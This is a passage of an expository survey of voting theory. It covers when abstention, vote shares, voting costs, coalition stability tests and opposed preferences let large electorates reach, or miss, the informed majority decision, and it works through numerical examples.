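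Abstention by less-informed voters makes the result only modestly more reliable. In a population of n people, the chance that the wrong side wins shrinks roughly as exp[−n(√v₊ − √v₋)²], where v₊ and v₋ are the shares of the population who vote for the right side and the wrong side. If expertise is evenly spread, a group of 78 whose less-informed members abstain when they should is about as reliable as a group of 100 in which everyone votes. In an electorate of millions, the right side is almost certain to win either way if the model holds.

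Abstention can help even when everyone is equally well placed to learn the truth. *Voluntary Voting* (Krishna and Morgan 2009) examines signals that are more accurate in one state than in the other, including the 0.9 and 0.4 signals of the previous section. With those signals, an l multiplies the odds of low risk by 6, while an h multiplies the odds of high risk by only 2.25. Since all ballots count equally, voters who see h should vote less often than those who see l.

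If the eleven voters all vote as their signals point, they are right about 88% of the time. If some of those who see h vote for the status quo instead, the group can reach 92%. But they are right about 95% of the time if everyone who sees l votes for the status quo, while those who see h vote for the restriction about half the time and otherwise abstain. Nobody then votes against her own evidence. Krishna and Morgan show that in their model, everyone who votes does so sincerely once people may abstain, so the earlier conflict between honest and strategic voting comes from compelling people to vote.

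The average voter's signal improves the decision in all these cases, but adding one more ballot of a particular kind can still make it worse. The objection therefore fails against abstaining when votes count equally, but it is a sound objection to counting them equally, because a procedure that gave the abstainers' evidence its proper weight would do better.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that abstaining has the same effect as handing one's vote to everyone who does vote, in proportion to the votes they cast. People who hold many votes each could therefore reproduce the best weights exactly by casting only some of their votes. They would have to agree on a common scale, but according to the paper, they are unlikely to know the right one.

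Voters could also delegate their votes to particular people. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) finds that this can improve on abstention in elections of any size. It cites work in which delegation to better-informed acquaintances does worse than an ordinary majority vote, because a few people collect too much power. In the experiments in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022), volunteers delegated more often than they should have.

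Deference also makes sense only towards people who want the same thing. McMurray considers an electorate in which a share ρ of the voters wants one alternative in each state and the rest have opposed preferences. He finds that some people abstain as long as ρ is above one half, but their number drops quickly as ρ falls. If ρ is 0.7, two people chosen at random share a goal only 58% of the time. With evenly spread expertise, his formula gives a threshold of about 52% and a turnout of about 96%, compared with 59% when everyone agrees. Few voters therefore have reason to abstain when a substantial minority is opposed, even if most of the electorate shares a goal.

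### When vote shares matter

All these arguments assume that a vote matters only if it changes the winner. But a president may attempt more after a landslide than after a narrow win, and under proportional representation each party's share of the vote determines its seats. *The Marginal Voter's Curse* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2018) therefore lets policy depend partly on who wins and partly on vote shares.

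Poorly informed voters still have a reason to abstain, but it no longer depends on ties. Suppose one side has three of five votes, or 60%. Another vote for that side raises its share by seven points, to 67%, while a vote for the other side lowers it by ten, to 50%. The better side is usually ahead, so a mistaken vote usually moves policy further than a correct one. Herrera and colleagues call this the marginal voter's curse.

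If only vote shares matter, a vote in a large electorate raises the right side's expected share only if it is more likely to be right than the average vote, so anyone below the average should abstain. Without partisans, the average rises each time the least accurate voters leave, so more voters fall below it and, in the limit, nearly everyone abstains except the best-informed. Partisans stop this process because half of them always vote for the wrong side, which holds the average down. If half of the population are partisans, evenly divided between the two sides, and expertise among the contingent voters is evenly spread, then 73% of the contingent voters vote, compared with 87% when only winning matters.

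Herrera and colleagues also claim that the original curse is a knife-edge case, because if vote shares have any influence on policy, however small, turnout in a very large electorate approaches the level it would have if only vote shares mattered. With 100 people at McMurray's equilibrium, evenly spread expertise and no partisans, the chance of a tie is about two in a billion. A mistaken vote, however, is certain to lower the right side's share by about 1.4 percentage points, while a correct vote raises it by about 0.25. Even if policy responds only slightly to vote shares, that response matters far more than the possibility of a tie.

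This undermines the earlier models' exact turnout figures but strengthens the case for abstaining. The result also depends on how policy responds to a lead. If policy moved in proportion to the lead as a fraction of all eligible voters, rather than of those who voted, each ballot would have the same effect and nobody would need to abstain. Herrera and colleagues leave open which description fits real elections. Voters must also be able to predict vote shares closely. If they are unsure which way the electorate leans, the chance of a tie falls only in proportion to 1/n, no faster than one ballot's effect on the vote share, so both considerations still matter in a large election.

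When policy depends on vote shares, the result is worse for contingent voters too. Adding one partisan to each side doesn't change who wins, but it cuts a majority from three votes of five (60%) to four of seven (57%), which moves policy away from what informed voters would choose.

### What voting costs change

Voting takes time, and in a large electorate even a small inconvenience outweighs one ballot's chance of deciding the result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer accept that no one would vote in their model if it included this inconvenience. Their explanation of abstention therefore works best for people who are already at the polls, like the Illinois voters who skipped the amendment.

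Low turnout need not produce the wrong result. Krishna and Morgan suppose that the cost of voting differs from person to person and can be arbitrarily close to zero. As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls towards zero, but the number who vote grows without limit. If that number stopped growing, each voter would keep a real chance of deciding the result, so more people with very low costs would vote. Those who do vote follow their signals, and the right side wins with probability approaching 1. In one of their examples, with about 100 eligible people and signals that are right 75% of the time in one state and 67% in the other, 15% of those whose signal favours the first state vote, and 18% of those whose signal favours the second.

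If voting takes everyone at least some minimum time or effort, the number of voters stops growing and the result fails. Krishna and Morgan propose making voting easier. They oppose compulsory voting because it would impose that burden on everyone and lead to the same decision.

Their conclusion also requires that the effort of voting be unrelated to opinion. When it is, people with different signals still vote at different rates, as in the example, but the gap is too small to put the wrong side ahead. Meir and Ghalme study voters who already know which side they prefer, and let one side's supporters find voting easier than the other's. If these voters correctly estimate their chance of being pivotal, only those who find voting almost effortless turn out, and a minority can win nearly every time because it has more such supporters than the majority does. For example, retired people who live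 across the road from a polling station could outvote a larger number of shift workers.

However, voters may misjudge their chance of being pivotal. Meir and Ghalme also consider voters who feel pivotal whenever they expect a close race, regardless of how many others are voting. Large numbers can then turn out in equilibrium, but the two sides are nearly tied. The side with more support among those who vote wins almost surely only if its percentage lead shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the electorate's size, n, grows. If the lead shrinks faster, each side's chance of winning approaches one half.

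Concern for other people can also keep turnout high. *Altruism and Voting* (Evren, 2012) assumes that some voters are altruistic and that nobody knows exactly how many of each side's supporters are altruistic. This uncertainty keeps the chance of a tie from falling too fast as the electorate grows. Suppose the right decision is worth ten dollars to each of a million people, and one ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of securing it. The ballot is then worth ten dollars to a voter who counts everyone's benefit as her own. It is still worth ten dollars to her if the electorate is ten times larger and the chance ten times smaller.

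## The case for judging voting plans by what groups could gain

The 45 voters in Mandler's example were stuck in a bad equilibrium because a Bayes Nash equilibrium requires only that no voter can gain by changing plans alone. Game theorists also have stricter tests, based on whether groups could gain by changing plans together. When voting plans pass one of these tests, large electorates nearly always reach the informed majority decision, provided that the contingent voters agree about what they want in each state.

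### Two tests for groups

The game theorist Robert Aumann defined strong equilibrium in 1959. As Aumann (1960) restates it in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, a set of plans is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their plans while everyone else's stay the same. A coalition can be one person, the whole electorate or anything in between. Aumann was thinking of people who play the same game repeatedly and would eventually abandon any arrangement that some group could improve on. That describes parties, which contest every election, better than it describes voters in a single referendum.

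Han and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, in which a departure counts if no member loses and at least one gains. In the three-voter example from the first section, if all three vote informatively, the contingent voter gains and the two partisans neither gain nor lose. The original plans therefore fail this version of the test, but they pass Aumann's because the partisans have nothing to gain.

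Either version may give too much weight to coalitions' threats. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers people who can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. Their agreements matter only if they would keep them, so under coalition-proof equilibrium, a coalition's departure counts only if no smaller group within it would then gain by a further departure that would itself last.

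Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how strong and coalition-proof equilibria differ. Two players each decide whether to cooperate. Both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she loses 1 and the other gets 2. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to refuse. This equilibrium is not strong, because both would gain by agreeing to cooperate, but it is coalition-proof, because each would then break the agreement to get 2 instead of 1.

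Some games have no equilibrium that passes even the weaker test. In another of Moreno and Wooders's examples, three people each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two each win a penny from the third; otherwise, they each lose a penny to her. In every equilibrium, the first two could gain by agreeing on a side, and neither would then want to back out. If they can toss one coin and both follow it, an equilibrium does pass the test, because the third player can no longer predict their choice and they cannot do any better.

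The choice of test matters less when voters share a goal. Suppose all the contingent voters value the outcomes alike and agree on the plan that is best for them given how the partisans vote. By McLennan's argument, no subgroup of them can gain by breaking the agreement. A bad equilibrium that the contingent voters could escape together therefore fails both tests.

### Two verdicts on the same plans

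*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) uses the 0.9 and 0.4 signals to show how far the one-voter test and the group test can diverge. Its voters are landlords deciding on a housing tax, but the example works equally well for 1,001 contingent voters deciding on the pandemic restriction by simple majority, with an even prior.

Suppose they all vote for the restriction regardless of their signals. No single ballot can change the result, so this is a Bayes Nash equilibrium, although the result is wrong whenever the risk is low. If they all followed their signals, about 90% would vote for the restriction when the risk is high and 40% when it is low, and the right side would almost always win. The whole electorate would therefore gain by switching to voting on their signals.

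Informative voting is not a Bayes Nash equilibrium, because a voter who reasons as if her vote is pivotal chooses the status quo even after seeing h. But her switch raises the chance of the right result by only about seven in a trillion. Informative voting goes wrong in four of every 100 billion elections, so all 1,001 voters acting together could not raise the chance by more than that. A group test that ignores tiny gains therefore accepts informative voting, whereas the one-voter test rejects it and accepts a plan that fails in half of all elections.

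Tiny gains are safe to ignore only while few people pursue them. If a share d of the voters always chose the status quo and the rest followed their signals, support for the restriction when the risk is high would be 0.9 × (1 − d), which falls below one half once d exceeds 44%. Up to that point, voters who choose the status quo because they imagine a tie do no harm. But if everyone imagined a tie and expected the others to follow their signals, the restriction would never pass.

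The two tests also differ less in small electorates. For the eleven voters considered earlier, informative voting would pass a group test only if the test allowed a gain of eight percentage points.

### Why the test is approximate

Han and colleagues show that an exact strong equilibrium may not exist. In their example, two contingent voters face a bloc of partisans who support the restriction and a bloc, one person smaller, who oppose it. The prior is even, signals are right 80% of the time in both states, and a simple majority decides. Three arrangements give the following expected payoffs:

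| Arrangement | Each supporter | Each contingent voter | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both contingent voters and one supporter follow their signals | 50.396 | 85.12 | 50.396 |
| B: only the two contingent voters follow their signals | 66.14 | 75.2 | 34.46 |
| C: one contingent voter follows her signal, the other always votes for the status quo | 50.3 | 76 | 50.3 |

In A, three informed votes decide the election, which suits the contingent voters. But the supporter who follows her signal can do better by always voting for the restriction, which leads to B. The supporters are now one vote ahead, and the restriction passes unless both contingent voters oppose it. One of them can cancel that lead by always voting for the status quo, which leads to C. Only one informed vote is left, so the contingent voters would like the supporter to follow her signal again. She is willing, because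 the restriction would pass just as often overall as in C but more often when the risk is high, and she values it slightly more then. That leads back to A. Han and colleagues prove that every other arrangement also has some group that would leave it.

Under the coalition-proof test, the cycle stops at C because any group that wants to leave C needs help from a partisan who would then break the agreement.

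Ignoring small gains would not stop the cycle, because the contingent voters gain nine points by moving from C to A. The example works for an electorate of any size, but only because the partisan blocs are one vote apart and there are never more than two contingent voters. If contingent voters are a fixed share of a growing electorate and neither partisan camp can win alone, one broken promise no longer changes much. The remaining gains are tiny, like the seven in a trillion above, and the approximate version of strong equilibrium excludes them because it counts a departure only if no member loses and at least one gains more than ε.

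### Why groups plan before they see the evidence

Han and colleagues also assume that groups compare their expected payoffs before anyone receives a signal, since voters in their model cannot confer afterwards. For example, a party can agree in March on how its members will respond to whatever they learn by May, but the members cannot meet in May to share what they have learned.

The assumption matters because a large group that met after the signals arrived could count them. If 400 members with the 0.9 and 0.4 signals found that 360 of them had seen h, they would know that the risk was high, and the problem of voting without full information would largely disappear. Planning in advance also puts voters of the same type in the same position. After the signals arrive, someone who saw h and someone who saw l may disagree about whether a pact is worth keeping, which makes it hard to say what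 would benefit the group.

### When good plans and stable plans coincide

The main theorem in Han and colleagues' paper concerns electorates with fixed shares of partisans, who always vote for their own side, and contingent voters, who all agree in each state. As the electorate grows,

- if the probability of the informed majority decision approaches 1, the voting plans are an approximate strong equilibrium, and ε shrinks to zero;
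- if it does not approach 1, there are arbitrarily large electorates in which some group can leave the plans with no member losing and at least one gaining more than a fixed amount.

So a plan is stable against groups exactly when it gives the right result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) proved that voters in equilibrium choose well. By the present theorem, any plan by which they choose badly is unstable. Han (2026), in *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting*, describes the result in terms of the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. If welfare is measured by the chance of the informed majority decision, the worst equilibrium becomes as good as the best possible outcome as the electorate grows.

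To see why good plans are stable, suppose that the restriction almost always passes when the risk is high and almost always fails when it is low. If a group left the plan and the result stayed nearly as reliable, each side's chance of winning in each state would hardly change, and neither would anyone's payoff. The group could therefore gain much only if its departure made the result much less reliable.

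Contingent voters would not join a group that departs from the plan, because they already get what they want whether the risk is high or low and can only lose, so any such group must consist of partisans. Let x be the probability that the risk is high and the departure blocks a restriction that would have passed, and let y be the probability that the risk is low and the departure passes one that would have failed. In Han and colleagues' pandemic example, the restriction is worth 6 points to a supporter when the risk is high and 2 when it is low, so she gains only if 2y exceeds 6x. Stopping the restriction is worth 2 points to an opponent when the risk is high and 7 when it is low, so he gains only if 2x exceeds 7y. These conditions cannot both hold, so supporters and opponents never depart together. A group from one camp alone cannot gain either, because its members already cast every vote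 for their side.

This step assumes that a high risk makes even partisan opponents dislike the restriction less and even partisan supporters value it more. Han explains the assumption by dividing each person's payoff into a fixed taste for one side and a part that depends on the facts and shifts in the same direction for everybody. Partisans are people whose taste outweighs the second part. If supporters cared more about getting the restriction when the risk was low, and opponents cared more about stopping it when the risk was high, both camps could gain by agreeing to pass it in the first case and reject it in the second. The contingent voters must also agree with one another, because if their preferences are opposed, an organised minority may be able to upset a good plan.

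The proof also limits how much a group can gain. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to B, and the plans produce the informed majority decision with probability A, they are an approximate strong equilibrium with

ε = 2B(B + 1)(1 − A).

With payoffs from 0 to 8, as in the pandemic example, ε is 144 × (1 − A). If the result is right 99.99% of the time, no departure that leaves every member at least as well off can raise any member's payoff by more than about 0.014 points. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is 1.44 points, which is a weak guarantee. The true limit is probably lower, but the theorem is still of little use for committees.

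The converse is easier to prove. If the plans often give the wrong result and the contingent voters have another plan that almost never does, they can switch to it together and each gain a definite amount. They don't need the partisans' help, and the partisans cannot stop them. For example, the sincere voters in one of the earlier examples supported the restriction after either signal and got an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. If they had followed their signals in a large electorate, they would have got almost 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5.

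Han and colleagues prove a similar theorem for more than two levels of risk, where each voter has her own level at which she starts to favour the restriction. Their example has three levels and four groups of five voters, and the restriction needs 12 of the 20 votes. One group never wants it, one wants it only at the highest level, one wants it at the upper two levels and one always wants it. An informed electorate would therefore adopt it only at the highest level, when 15 voters want it. But Han and colleagues count the group that wants it at the upper two levels among the supporters, and assume that these voters vote for it whatever they see. That is a stronger assumption than in the two-level case, because these voters would prefer the status quo at the lowest level.

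### Building a plan that works

The theorem depends on a good plan existing in every such electorate. Han and colleagues show how to construct one, using the earlier case in which the threshold is 60%, 20% of voters are partisans for the restriction, 30% are partisans against it, and signals are right 75% of the time in H and 80% in L.

When the risk is high, informative voting gives the restriction an expected 57.5% of the vote, which is below the threshold, so adding voters makes its defeat more likely. In that case, the restriction passes by chance 53% of the time with 20 voters, but only about 4% of the time with 500.

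The construction starts with a plan that ignores the evidence. If each contingent voter supports the restriction with probability 0.8 whatever she sees, expected support is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% in both states, exactly at the threshold. The voters then raise this probability by some amount a after h and lower it by some amount b after l. Support rises when the risk is high if 0.75a is more than 0.25b, and it falls when the risk is low if 0.2a is less than 0.8b. Any a between one third of b and four times b satisfies both conditions. In general,

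P(l|H)/P(h|H) < a/b < P(l|L)/P(h|L),

and there is always room between the two limits, because h is more common when the risk is high.

Han and colleagues choose a = 0.16 and b = 0.3. A contingent voter then supports the restriction with probability 0.96 after h and 0.5 after l, and expected support is

0.2 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 62.25% if the risk is high, and

0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 49.6% if the risk is low.

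With 500 voters, the restriction now passes about 98% of the time when the risk is high and almost never when it is low. In the pandemic example, a contingent voter's payoff is 3 if a needed restriction passes, 1 if a needed restriction fails, and 8 if the status quo remains when the risk is low. The prior probability of high risk is 0.4. In a large electorate, her expected payoff is close to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 under informative voting and close to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6 under the new plan, which is the most she can get. Half of those who see evidence of low risk now vote for the restriction despite that evidence, to make up for the opponents' lead and the high threshold.

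A voter who imagines that her ballot is pivotal would not follow this plan. Support for the restriction is 2.25 points above the threshold when the risk is high and more than 10 points below it when the risk is low. With 500 voters, a ballot is over five billion times as likely to be pivotal when the risk is high as when it is low. She would therefore always vote for the restriction, even after l. If every contingent voter did the same, the restriction would get 70% of the vote in both states.

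The voters can pass both tests with a different plan. If they always support the restriction after h and support it about 59% of the time after l, expected support is 65% when the risk is high and 54% when it is low. In a large electorate, a pivotal vote is then about equally likely in both states, so voters who see h want to support the restriction and those who see l are willing to randomise. McLennan's argument shows that some plan passes both tests whenever the contingent voters value the outcomes alike, because their best plan is a Bayes Nash equilibrium and almost always gives the right result in a large electorate. The tests therefore disagree about other plans. The one-voter test accepts some equilibria that everyone would be glad to leave, and the group test accepts some good plans from which a single voter could gain a negligible amount by deviating.

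### How large a margin a plan needs

Han and colleagues give a way to check a plan without working out anyone's incentives. For each state, the margin is the right side's expected vote share minus the share it needs. In the worked example, when the risk is high, the restriction has an expected share of 62.25% and needs 60%, a margin of 2.25 points. When the risk is low, the status quo has an expected share of 50.4% and needs 40%, a margin of 10.4 points. The smaller of the two margins is called f.

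If all voters of a given type follow the same plan at every size of electorate, f barely changes as the electorate grows, and the plan works in the limit exactly when f is positive. Informative voting has an f of −2.5 points here, so it fails. If plans vary with the size of the electorate, the condition is that √N × f grows without limit, where N is the number of voters. Chance moves the vote share by an amount proportional to 1/√N, and the margin has to outgrow it. With 10,000 voters the standard deviation of the vote share is at most half a percentage point, so a margin of 2.25 points is comfortable. A margin that shrank in step with 1/√N would leave a lasting chance of error. (Han and colleagues leave open one unusual case, in which the margin shrinks this fast and almost nobody's vote is random.)

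By the equivalence theorem, the same calculation shows whether a group could gain by leaving the plan. It does not determine which plan voters should choose, because many pairs of probabilities give a positive margin. Some are better than 0.96 and 0.5. For example, if contingent voters always support the restriction after h and support it 62% of the time after l, the margin is over 5 points in both states.

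### A lone voter is not a coalition

The obvious objection to judging voting plans by what groups could gain is that people vote alone. A voter chooses only her own ballot, and the fact that she would gain if 200,000 others changed theirs too gives her no reason to change hers. Deng and colleagues write that reasoning about pivotal votes disregards coalitions altogether, whereas in a strong equilibrium a group's power depends on its size. The objector can reply that a single voter has no such power.

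The objection weakens the theorem's claim about bad plans more than its claim about good ones. Good plans do not need coalitions to form, since the claim is only that coalitions would not upset them. But bad plans are unstable only if somebody organises a group to abandon them. If nobody does, 1,001 people can go on voting for the restriction in both states.

Parties are one way for groups of voters to coordinate. adambrown.info's *Rational choice theory and the paradox of not voting*, a set of notes on a 2004 review by Feddersen, describes models in which leaders put effort into mobilising like-minded voters. A leader who can move 100,000 votes has a real chance of changing the result, so the effort can be worthwhile for her even though no single follower's ballot matters. She can also recommend a plan before the evidence arrives. For example, she could get half of those who see l to vote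 for the restriction by asking those born in the first half of the year to do so.

However, parties mostly organise partisans, who already vote the way their camp wants. In the worked example, the voters who have to change how they vote are the contingent voters, whom Feddersen and Pesendorfer call independents, and they are the least likely to have a party to organise them. Some other body, such as a newspaper or a doctors' association, would have to coordinate them, and they would have to trust that it shared their goal.

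Another answer is that people can reason as members of a group without meeting its other members. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that some voters are rule utilitarians. A rule utilitarian asks which rule would be best for society if everyone like her followed it, and gets some satisfaction from following it herself. In his 1977 example, a fixed number of people vote for the worse of two candidates, and enough rule utilitarians turn out to outvote them.

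Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, develop this into a theory of turnout for elections in which voting is costly and no ballot is ever pivotal. In the 2002 draft, they object that Harsanyi never explains why anyone votes for the worse candidate. If everyone agreed about which was better, one vote would be enough, and the best rule would have almost everybody stay at home. Their model has two groups with different preferences, and the share of the population in each is uncertain. Every member asks which rule would serve her group best, given what the other group does. The best rule is always a cut-off, where members vote if their cost of voting is below it and abstain otherwise. Although nobody gives orders, the election becomes a game between two groups, each choosing a cut-off.

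The model produces substantial turnout, which varies much as it would if voters were calculating their chances of being pivotal. Turnout is highest when the groups are equal in size and falls towards zero as one group becomes very small. The minority turns out at a higher rate than the majority, but the majority still wins more than half the time.

These predictions concern whether people vote, and every voter in the model already knows which candidate she prefers. But the same reasoning applies to contingent voters, since asking which rule would be best for voters like oneself amounts to looking for the group's best plan. A voter who reasons this way asks what would happen if the contingent voters all responded to their signals in a given way, rather than what a tie would imply. She then does her part in the best plan.

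How a voter should act for the group depends on how many others will do the same. The voters in Feddersen and Sandroni's model judge a rule by the result it would actually produce, allowing for people who ignore it. In the worked example, suppose that some contingent voters adopt the plan whose probabilities are 0.96 and 0.5, and the rest follow their signals. The restriction then reaches 60% when the risk is high only if at least 53% of contingent voters adopt the plan. If only a quarter of them are willing to follow any rule, that quarter should always vote for the restriction. Expected support is then 60.6% when the risk is high and 40% when it is low, so the right side is ahead in both states. But if all the contingent voters followed that rule, the restriction would get 70% whatever the risk. Judging how many others will act for the group is no easier than judging what a tie implies.

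This kind of reasoning may help even if voters are not very public-spirited. In *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, Alger and Laslier (2022) study voters who care partly about their own payoff and partly about what would happen if others acted as they do, an attitude they call partial Kantian morality. In equilibrium, these voters coordinate better and make better use of their combined evidence than purely self-interested voters do, even if their moral motivation is modest.

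It is less clear whether actual voters think in terms of group rules. In *Ethical Voting in Heterogenous Groups*, Grillo (2020) objects that when group members differ in how much they care, the rule-utilitarian account makes the strength of a person's preference irrelevant to whether she votes. Two people with the same preferred candidate and cost of voting would have the same duty to vote, even if one hardly minded who won. Grillo points out that this conflicts with the evidence on who turns out.

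## The case that informed majorities can lose without any coalition

The results that favour large elections all assume that voters share some interest. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 model, for example, every voter wants the restriction at least as much when the risk is higher. Many political questions don't fit this pattern. Bhattacharya (2021), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, gives the example of a city that votes on a tax to build a school before anyone knows which of two districts will get it. Call the districts Hill and Lake, and let the state be H if the school goes to Hill and L if it goes to Lake. Hill residents want the tax in H but not in L, and Lake residents want the reverse.

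An uninformed Hill resident therefore cannot safely leave the decision to better-informed voters. The votes for the tax may come from neighbours who have learned that the school is coming to Hill, or from Lake residents who have learned that it is not. In the second case, a tie means only that the Lake residents are better informed, and she should vote against the tax. An informed majority can then lose even though every voter acts alone and does as well as she can.

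### Which voters still face the curse

In *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, Kim and Fey (2005) add a second group of contingent voters, with opposed preferences, to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of abstention. They find that only the larger group faces the swing voter's curse. Suppose Hill has slightly more residents than Lake. Informed Hill residents then tend to outnumber informed Lake residents, so an uninformed Hill resident who is indifferent between the two sides does better to abstain. Any outcome that helps her hurts an uninformed Lake resident equally, so he does better to vote.

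One of their numerical examples, scaled to 1,000 people, has 300 who always oppose the tax, 10 who always support it, 350 contingent voters in Hill and 340 in Lake. One in ten of the contingent voters knows where the school will go. In one equilibrium, people vote as follows:

| Votes for the tax v. against | School goes to Hill | School goes to Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans | 10 v. 300 | 10 v. 300 |
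| Informed Hill residents | 35 v. 0 | 0 v. 35 |
| Informed Lake residents | 0 v. 34 | 34 v. 0 |
| Uninformed Lake residents | 306 v. 0 | 306 v. 0 |
| Uninformed Hill residents (299 abstain) | 0 v. 16 | 0 v. 16 |
| Total | 351 v. 350 | 350 v. 351 |
| If everyone knew the site | 360 v. 640 | 350 v. 650 |

An informed electorate would reject the tax wherever the school went, but here it passes if the school goes to Hill, against the wishes of 640 of every 1,000 people.

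Opponents of the tax start with a lead of 290 votes. The 306 uninformed Lake residents vote for the tax, which puts supporters ahead by 16, and 16 uninformed Hill residents vote against it, which restores the tie. The informed voters then decide the outcome, and Hill has a majority of one among them. The race is equally close in both states, so a tie is no evidence about the school's site. Uninformed Hill residents are indifferent between abstaining and voting against the tax, and would lose by voting for it, which is why Lake residents do best to vote for it. Yet Lake residents lose in both states, because they pay for the school when its site is Hill and don't get it when its site is Lake.

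The margin is so thin that the wrong result is reliable only in a huge electorate. With a million people, the tax leads by about 1,000 votes on average when the school goes to Hill, and it would still lose by chance about one time in ten. With ten million people, it would almost never lose.

The equilibrium also requires the partisan lead (290) to be larger than Hill's lead over Lake (10), or an informed majority would side with Hill anyway, and smaller than the number of uninformed Lake residents (306), or they could not overturn the partisan lead. If 15% of contingent voters knew the site instead of 10%, only 289 Lake residents would be uninformed, and every equilibrium would give the informed majority decision. Kim and Fey conclude that better information and evenly matched parties both protect the majority. When their conditions hold, the disappointed majority can be nearly two-thirds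 of the electorate. This happens when opponents, Hill residents and Lake residents each make up about a third of the electorate and hardly anyone always supports the tax.

### When support falls as the evidence grows

Bhattacharya found a more general condition in 2013, which Heese and Lauermann (2019) restate in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*. It concerns the share of the electorate that would prefer the tax if everybody put the probability of H at p. Large elections aggregate information if this share never falls as p rises. If it falls anywhere, they fail to for some combination of prior, signal accuracy and voting threshold.

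The pandemic restriction meets the condition because a higher risk can only increase support for it, but the school tax does not meet it. Suppose 55% of voters live in Hill, 40% live in Lake and 5% always oppose the tax. If everyone is sure that the school will go to Lake, 40% support the tax. As voters become less sure, Lake residents stop supporting the tax before many Hill residents start to, so support first falls and then rises, reaching 55% when everyone is sure that the school will go to Hill.

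In the 2021 paper, Bhattacharya puts voters and candidates on a line from left to right. If voters know which candidate is further left, the candidate a fully informed majority would choose wins, even if voters are unsure exactly where either candidate stands. This result can fail when voters don't know the order. For example, a little-known challenger may be well to the left or well to the right of a centrist incumbent. Voters on the left and right then have opposed preferences, like the residents of Lake and Hill, and the centrist corresponds to the status quo.

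He finds that a large electorate of this kind, deciding by simple majority, has essentially three equilibria. In the good equilibrium of the school example, enough Hill residents follow their signals for the tax to pass in H and fail in L.

In another, which he calls activist voting, a tie gives voters little information about the site, and most people in both districts prefer not to risk the tax. Only those with the most to gain vote for it, and only when their signals are favourable. A signal pointing to Hill leads some Hill residents to support the tax and some Lake residents not to, so support is the same in both states and too low for the tax to pass in either.

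The third is block voting. Everyone votes as if the school were going to Lake, so all of Hill votes against the tax, almost all of Lake votes for it, and it fails with about 40%. A few nearly indifferent Lake residents still respond to their signals, so support is very slightly higher when the school is going to Lake. The race is then slightly closer, which in a large electorate makes a tie strong evidence that the school is going to Lake. Hill residents who imagine a tie therefore vote against the tax, and it fails even when the school is going to Hill and 55% of the electorate would have voted for it had they known.

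The failure Kim and Fey describe depends on how many people are partisans and how many are informed, and neither number depends on the accuracy of the signals, the prior or the size of the smaller group. Bhattacharya suggests that these two factors could explain why voters so often reject change, as when Australians passed only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments. The Australian record is weak evidence, since informed voters might have rejected most of the amendments too.

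### When other people's support is bad news

Hill and Lake residents know in advance which group they belong to. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025) show in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* that a good policy can also lose when voters all have the same prospects and don't yet know who will gain.

Ann, Bella and Carol vote on a reform. If it passes, two of them gain 2 each and the third loses 3. If it fails, everyone gets 0. Each of them is equally likely to be the loser, so the reform is worth (2 + 2 − 3)/3 = 1/3 to each in expectation. It would pass 3–0 if nobody knew anything more, and 2–1 if everyone knew who the loser was.

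Now suppose that each woman has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of privately learning whether she will gain or lose. Anyone who learns that she will gain votes for the reform, anyone who learns that she will lose votes against it, and anyone who learns nothing votes against it. To see that this is an equilibrium, check each kind of voter:

- A woman who knows she will gain gets 2 if the reform passes and 0 if it fails, so she has no reason to vote against it.
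- A woman who knows she will lose gets −3 if it passes, so she has no reason to vote for it.
- If Ann knows nothing, her vote matters only when Bella and Carol split. Say Bella votes for the reform and Carol against. Bella must know that she will gain, so the loser is either Ann or Carol.

If Carol is the loser, she is certain to vote against the reform. If Ann is the loser, Carol will gain and votes against it only if she doesn't know that, which has a probability of 0.9. Ann's chance of gaining is therefore 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, down from 67%. At those odds the reform is worth 0.53 × 2 − 0.47 × 3 ≈ −0.37 to Ann, so she votes against it.

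No voter wants to switch her vote, and the reform passes only if both of the women who stand to gain know it, which happens 1% of the time. If anything one of them learned became public, the reform would pass about 84% of the time. When the chance of being informed is λ, Ann's probability of gaining is 1/(2 − λ), and the equilibrium exists as long as λ is below one third.

The problem is worse in a larger electorate. Suppose 200 of 300 voters will gain from a reform and few people know which group they are in. If only informed winners vote for the reform, a tie means that 150 of the 200 winners have voted for it. That leaves 50 winners among the other 150 voters, so an uninformed voter's chance of gaining is one in three. Ali and colleagues show that in large electorates with these payoffs, the reform can lose in equilibrium even when almost two-thirds of voters know how it will affect them.

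Whether the better policy can lose depends on whether good news for others is bad news for oneself. If voters are unsure how many people will gain, another person's good news may mean that the reform helps nearly everyone. Ali and colleagues call a choice adversely correlated if an uninformed voter would turn against the reform on learning that a certain number of other people, at most half of them, will all gain. When private information is scarce, an adversely correlated choice has an equilibrium in which the worse policy wins almost surely. If the choice is not adversely correlated, the better policy wins almost surely in every equilibrium. News about only the total number of winners never causes the problem.

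Compensation can also remove it. If each of the two winners paid the loser 1.1, the payoffs would be 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. A voter with an even chance of gaining would then want the reform, and it would pass almost surely in every equilibrium when few people are informed.

### A sender who releases information

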